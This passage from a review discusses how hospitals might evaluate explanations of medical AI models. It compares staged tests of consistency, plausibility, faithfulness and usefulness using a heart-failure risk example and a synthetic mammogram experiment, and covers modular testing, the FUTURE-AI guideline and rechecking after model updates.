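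The faithfulness criterion varies least between specialties, because a false account of the model can mislead a surgeon as easily as a nurse. A hospital could require a faithfulness test for every system and let each department choose the form of explanation, the acceptable waiting time and the clinical ratings. The hospital would have to set the test's threshold itself, preferably before seeing the results.

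## Staged checks before clinical use

In a staged evaluation, inexpensive tests on stored data come first, and clinicians see only the explanations that pass. Suppose a developer wants to know which of 16 heatmap methods help radiologists. A trial with a separate group of 30 radiologists for each method would need 480 people. If a computer could first rule out 14 methods using scans the hospital already has, the trial would need only 60, but the early tests must reject the right methods for this to work.

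### From data to deployment

In their 2024 cardiac review, Salih and colleagues describe the process that includes such tests. Researchers choose data that suit the disease, the budget and the time available. They train a model and check its performance, for example on a separate set of patients. They then pick an explanation method that fits the model and the data, evaluate its explanations, and decide whether to trust and deploy the model.

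Choosing a simple model early in this process can make some of the later tests unnecessary. Salih and colleagues recommend trying both simple and complex models and keeping the simpler one if they perform about equally well, as they typically do on simple tables of data. The heart-failure formula is simple enough that a hospital could print its weights next to each risk estimate. The hospital would then not need a separate explanation method, which might hide the hospital code.

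People can still misread a transparent model. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) cites research in which people found linear models confusing. Drawings of decision trees also misled people into thinking that the feature at the top of the tree was the most important. A hospital that shows clinicians a model's actual weights can skip the tests of faithfulness, but it still needs to test the explanation with clinicians.

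Some researchers doubt that a model needs explanations before hospitals can adopt it. In their 2023 article on cardiac imaging, Salih and colleagues report the view of Ghassemi and others that adoption should depend on rigorous validation, both on the developers' own data and on data from elsewhere. Ghassemi and others think explanations are more useful during development, for finding faults and biases. Explanation Y fits this view well because a developer can respond to it by removing the hospital code from the model, whereas a clinician can only distrust the estimate.

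In their 2024 review, Salih and colleagues recommend as an example a study that combined several tests but did not apply them in stages. In that study, Zhang and colleagues applied three explanation methods to a model of photoplethysmography, which uses light to record the pulse. They used two measures to compare the results with experts' annotations, and checked whether scores on these measures correlated with the model's performance. Salih and colleagues count this as both expert and proxy evaluation. But both measures compare explanations with the experts' annotations, so they test plausibility, and neither would reject the method behind explanation X.

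### Four stages for medical images

*Evaluating Explainability*, published in January 2026 by Miguel Lago and three colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), puts the tests in a fixed order. Its framework is for medical images, and mainly for heatmaps. Lago and colleagues wanted something simpler than the Clinical XAI Guidelines, which they think burden device makers and regulators by involving people in too many of the measurements.

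| Stage | Question | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the explanation stay similar when the image changes slightly? | Add noise or rotate the image, and compare the heatmaps |
| Plausibility | Does the explanation match what experts would mark? | Measure the overlap with an outlined lesion |
| Fidelity | Does the explanation reflect what the model used? | Randomise the model's weights, or remove features |
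| Usefulness | Does the explanation help clinicians do their task? | Compare accuracy or speed with and without the explanation |

Consistency here means stability, and fidelity means faithfulness. The first three stages use existing data. A method moves on to clinicians only after passing all three.

This order saves clinicians' time and keeps misleading explanations away from them. Lago and colleagues cite a study in which people reading medical images did worse when the researchers deliberately showed them wrong computer-generated marks. They also cite an experiment by Fuxin and colleagues on structured attention graphs, a more elaborate explanation than a heatmap. People took an average of 140% longer to study the graphs and answer questions, while heatmaps did not slow them down. When the researchers made the graphs interactive, response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose by 30%. The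 first three stages would not have predicted these effects, because those stages don't test how people read an explanation.

The results go on a scorecard that also lists the explanation method and software version, the intended users and task, any user studies, and the conditions in which the method is known to fail. This would help a hospital judge whether the results apply to its own patients. For example, a method that passed on mammograms of fatty breasts might fail on mammograms of dense breasts.

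Lago and colleagues set no passing thresholds. They want developers to define and justify their own for each application, since some tasks may need high consistency and others high fidelity. This flexibility is reasonable, but it lets a developer choose a threshold after seeing the scores. The paper also carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views or policy of the FDA, so a manufacturer that follows the framework has not met an official standard.

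### The mammogram experiment

To demonstrate the first three stages, Lago and colleagues used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. Because software had generated the images, they knew exactly where each lesion was. They could also vary the radiation dose, which would be unethical with real patients. The network they tested had learned to find lesions with a radius of 7 mm in fatty breasts, where its area under the curve was a perfect 1. They gave it 5 mm lesions instead, so that its performance would vary.

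They compared two heatmap methods. Eigen CAM finds the main patterns (principal components) in the network's internal feature maps and highlights the regions where they appear. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network one at a time to measure how much each contributes to the output.

In the consistency stage, the researchers changed the radiation dose and rotated the images. The network's accuracy stayed stable, but the heatmaps' similarity to the originals fluctuated notably. Some of this may be because the test was too severe. One published example was rotated by 50 degrees, although the stage is meant to cover only slight rotations. Both methods went on to the next stage because there was no pass mark.

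Ablation CAM was significantly more plausible than Eigen CAM because its heatmaps overlapped more with the lesions. An earlier version of *Evaluating Explainability* attributes the difference to Eigen CAM's more global view of the image, which can miss a small lesion.

To test fidelity, the researchers randomised layers of the network. In a separate test, they covered the region each heatmap highlighted most strongly and ran the network again. Covering Ablation CAM's region lowered the network's accuracy, but covering Eigen CAM's did not. They concluded that Ablation CAM was more faithful.

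Lago and colleagues stress that evaluators need to look at changes in both the heatmap and the accuracy. If the researchers had looked only at accuracy after randomising the layers, both methods would have seemed highly faithful. Randomising a network's weights ruins its accuracy regardless of the explanation method, so the loss of accuracy is no evidence about the method.

One of their examples is less convincing. When they covered the region a heatmap had highlighted, the heatmap changed a lot but the network's prediction stayed the same. They treat the large change as evidence that the heatmap is more faithful. Under a removal test, the unchanged prediction would count against the heatmap. The large change might also just mean that the method is unstable.

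Covering part of an image can lower a network's accuracy for reasons unrelated to how the network reaches its decisions. Synthetic images offer a partial solution, because software can generate the same breast with and without a lesion. Researchers can then replace the lesion with realistic healthy tissue instead of a blank patch.

Lago and colleagues did not test usefulness, so their experiment cannot show whether the first three stages select explanations that help radiologists. It also cannot show whether the stages are in the right order, because Ablation CAM did better on both plausibility and fidelity. A more demanding experiment would use a network that relied on a planted shortcut, such as a mark in the corner of the image, so that a faithful heatmap would be implausible.

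### Whether plausibility or faithfulness should come first

Lago and colleagues test plausibility before fidelity, whereas Jin and colleagues' guidelines put faithfulness first.

Suppose the hospital in the heart-failure example sets two pass marks. First, at least 80% of an explanation's attributions must go to recognised risk factors. Second, when the hospital sets any one feature to 0, the fall in risk must be within 0.05 of that feature's attribution. The table gives the results for the patient with all four features.

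| Test | Pass mark | Explanation X | Explanation Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility: share of attributions on recognised risk factors | At least 0.80 | 1.00 (pass) | 0.67 (fail) |
| Fidelity: largest error in an attribution | At most 0.05 | 0.30 (fail) | 0 (pass) |

Both methods pass the consistency stage because each gives a feature the same attribution in every patient who has it. If the hospital tests plausibility next, it discards Y. It then tests X for fidelity and discards that too. Clinicians receive no explanation, and the hospital has discarded Y even though it showed that the model used the hospital code.

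If the hospital checks faithfulness first, it rejects X immediately and keeps Y. In the previous section's example, Y also passed Jin and colleagues' next test, for informative plausibility.

Putting plausibility first has worse consequences if the hospital also uses a weak test of fidelity. Lago and colleagues suggest randomising the model's weights as one test, but the method behind X could pass it while hiding the hospital code. The hospital would then have rejected the accurate explanation and sent the false one to its clinicians.

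The two groups disagree about the order of the tests and, more fundamentally, about whether to reject an explanation that is faithful but implausible. If an explanation must pass both tests, the order does not change which explanations pass.

Lago and colleagues argue that an explanation that fails the plausibility test may lack meaningful insight, however closely it is connected to the model. This makes sense for a radiologist who wants help finding a lesion, because a heatmap that points elsewhere doesn't help. Plausibility is also easier to measure than fidelity when the lesion's position is known, since different tests of fidelity often give conflicting results.

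Jin and colleagues put faithfulness first because clinicians judge outputs by how sensible the explanations look, which misleads them if the explanations misdescribe the model. Another reason to test faithfulness first is that a removal test requires no expert, whereas with real scans an expert has to outline the lesions before a computer can score plausibility. Lago and colleagues avoided the need for expert outlines by using synthetic images.

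Lago and colleagues also give a good reason not to discard Y. They describe a heatmap that highlights patient information in the background of an image, which a flawed classifier had used to separate sick patients from healthy ones. This heatmap would be implausible but faithful. They conclude that evaluators should assess the two properties independently, which is hard to reconcile with a pipeline that stops at the first failure.

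Both tests use stored data, so a hospital can easily run them on every method and act on the combined result. It should reject unfaithful explanations, however plausible they are. Explanations that are both faithful and plausible can go on to clinicians. If an explanation is faithful but implausible, the hospital should ask the developers to examine the model. That would be the right outcome for Y, because retraining the model without the hospital code is safer than expecting clinicians to allow for it with every patient.

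More stages are not always better. Suppose each of three tests wrongly rejects one good method in five, and the errors are independent. Only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of the good methods will reach clinicians. The extra tests are worth this loss only if they detect different faults, because a method that gives plausible but wrong explanations would pass any number of plausibility tests.

### Testing the parts separately

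A staged pipeline usually passes or fails an explanation system as a whole. Sokol and Vogt object that such a test may not show which part of the system is at fault. They want evaluators to separate the predictive model, the algorithm that extracts information from it, the display that presents this information, and the way the system communicates with its users.

LIME illustrates the problem, because its algorithm alone has three parts. One represents the input in a form people can understand, another generates similar cases, and the third produces the explanation from the model's outputs for those cases. If a programming error gave every generated patient the hospital code, LIME would have no patients without the code for comparison, so it would give the code an attribution of 0, as X does. A removal test of the finished explanation would show that the attribution was wrong, and checking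 the generated patients would show why.

Sokol and Vogt compare their approach to software testing, which has four levels. For the heart-failure model, the tests could be:

- Unit test: run the explanation method without its display and compare its attributions with the changes in the model's output.
- Integration test: check that the display shows the attributions that the method calculated, including the one for the hospital code.
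- System test: run the whole system, from the patient's record to the clinician's screen.
- Acceptance test: have clinicians use the system for their real task.

X fails the unit test, so the hospital can reject it without involving clinicians. Y passes, but the display will still leave out the important information, the hospital code, if it shows only features that clinicians can act on, as the CLIX-M checklist advises. The hospital would need an integration test, the next level of testing, to detect this, because a unit test checks only the explanation method.

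Separate tests also help the hospital interpret a disappointing trial. If clinicians ignore the hospital code even though Y lists it, the method is sound but the display needs improvement. The hospital can make the entry more prominent and test the new display without repeating the faithfulness tests.

Sokol and Vogt treat correctness and effectiveness as separate properties. An effective explanation can do harm if it is incorrect, and a correct one is wasted effort if it is ineffective. They add that people may think a correct explanation is wrong, either because the model relied on a misleading correlation or because those people misunderstand the subject. Testing the parts separately helps distinguish these cases.

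Their approach could reduce the number of user studies, which are expensive and hard to repeat with a different design. They suggest that a new algorithm for a familiar kind of explanation needs only technical tests. For example, they would not require new user studies for every algorithm that produces counterfactual explanations (which describe what would have to change to get a different output), because researchers have already tested such explanations thoroughly with people.

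This exemption seems too generous. Sokol and Vogt themselves argue that the results of user studies tend not to hold outside the setting of the original study. People who understand a counterfactual explanation of a loan refusal may not know what to do with one about their risk of death. A hospital can reasonably rely on earlier studies to choose a format, but it still needs to test the finished system on its own task.

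The modular approach also suggests involving clinicians earlier than Lago and colleagues do. Before comparing 16 heatmap methods, a developer could show radiologists a few artificial heatmaps that mark each lesion perfectly. If even these did not help, there would be little point in finding which real method came closest to them. Jin and colleagues use sketches in a similar way. Sokol and Vogt do not prescribe a workflow, so developers would have to decide when to do this.

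### From stored data to patients

An explanation that does well on stored cases may work differently on a busy ward. Researchers therefore often run a small study in which clinicians use the system with real patients before starting a large trial. DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting these early studies. Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023), in *FUTURE-AI*, point out that such guidelines promote complete, standardised reports but don't set out how to develop or deploy a system. A study could therefore follow DECIDE-AI carefully even if the system gave clinicians a false explanation.

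The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes a design for prospective studies, which follow clinicians as they work. Researchers would compare three versions of a system: one that gives only a prediction, one that adds an explanation, and one that adds an explanation and a statement of uncertainty. They would record how often clinicians override the system, how often clinicians trust it too readily, and whether it fails for particular groups of patients.

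Overrides are hard to interpret without knowing whether the model was right. If clinicians who see Y override the heart-failure model more often for patients with the hospital code, the explanation may be helping them avoid mistakes. The same number of overrides among other patients could mean the explanation has made clinicians distrust good estimates. Researchers should report overrides separately for correct and incorrect outputs.

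Asking clinicians whether they understand an explanation covers only part of the last stage. For example, 30 clinicians assessed SHAP values for an FDA-authorised sepsis tool. Their assessments provided evidence about what Lago and colleagues call interpretability, but not about whether the SHAP values improved decisions.

FUTURE-AI is a guideline for medical AI systems that covers every stage from design to monitoring after deployment. A consortium of 117 experts from 50 countries developed it over two years, using a modified Delphi process with seven rounds of feedback and discussion. The version Lekadir and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2025 has 30 recommended practices under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability.

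According to the review *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, the guideline does not require every medical AI system to be explainable, but it recommends that developers discuss the need for explanations before they build the model. This discussion would come before all four of Lago and colleagues' stages and could settle how to use them. If clinicians want explanations to help them recognise unreliable estimates, developers should make faithfulness a strict requirement and should not reject an explanation for being implausible. If clinicians only want help finding small lesions, a plausibility threshold makes more sense.

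Experts from many countries and disciplines agreed on FUTURE-AI, so it has broader support than the guidelines in the previous section. But their agreement is not evidence that systems built to follow it explain their outputs better.

European data protection law gives developers another reason to consider explanations early. The veterinary review describes a "right to explanation" in the European Union, and says that the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits companies from making decisions that significantly affect a person solely with an algorithm. This prohibition may not apply to many systems that only advise clinicians, because the clinician makes the final decision. An explanation given to a patient can also be unfaithful without her noticing. If she asked about her risk estimate, X would look like a perfectly good answer.

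### Checking again after changes

These test results apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Suppose the developers retrain the heart-failure model, and the weight of raised creatinine rises from 0.10 to 0.25 while the weight of the hospital code falls from 0.30 to 0.15. If the software that produces Y still uses the old weights, two of its four attributions will each be wrong by 0.15. But for the patient with all four features, the model's output is still 0.95 and the attributions still add up to 0.90. A hospital that checked only this total would miss the error, whereas removing one feature at a time would reveal it.

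Explanations can also change when the model does not. In the mammogram experiment, the heatmaps changed with the radiation dose while the network's accuracy remained stable. A hospital that lowered the dose on its scanners and monitored only accuracy could therefore miss a decline in the quality of its explanations. It should also check the heatmaps for images taken at the new dose.

The hospital doesn't need to repeat every test after every change. It could keep a fixed set of cases and rerun the tests of consistency, plausibility and fidelity whenever the developers update the model or the explanation software. These cases should include some that the old model got wrong, and the hospital should add recent patients in case its population has changed. If only the display changes, the earlier results on faithfulness still hold, but the hospital needs to check that the display shows the attributions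 correctly and that clinicians can read them.

A new usefulness trial is harder to arrange, so the hospital should decide in advance what would make one necessary. A different form of explanation or a large change in the model's error rate would be a good reason. Clinicians who have learned to trust an accurate model may not look closely at its explanations after an update makes it less accurate.
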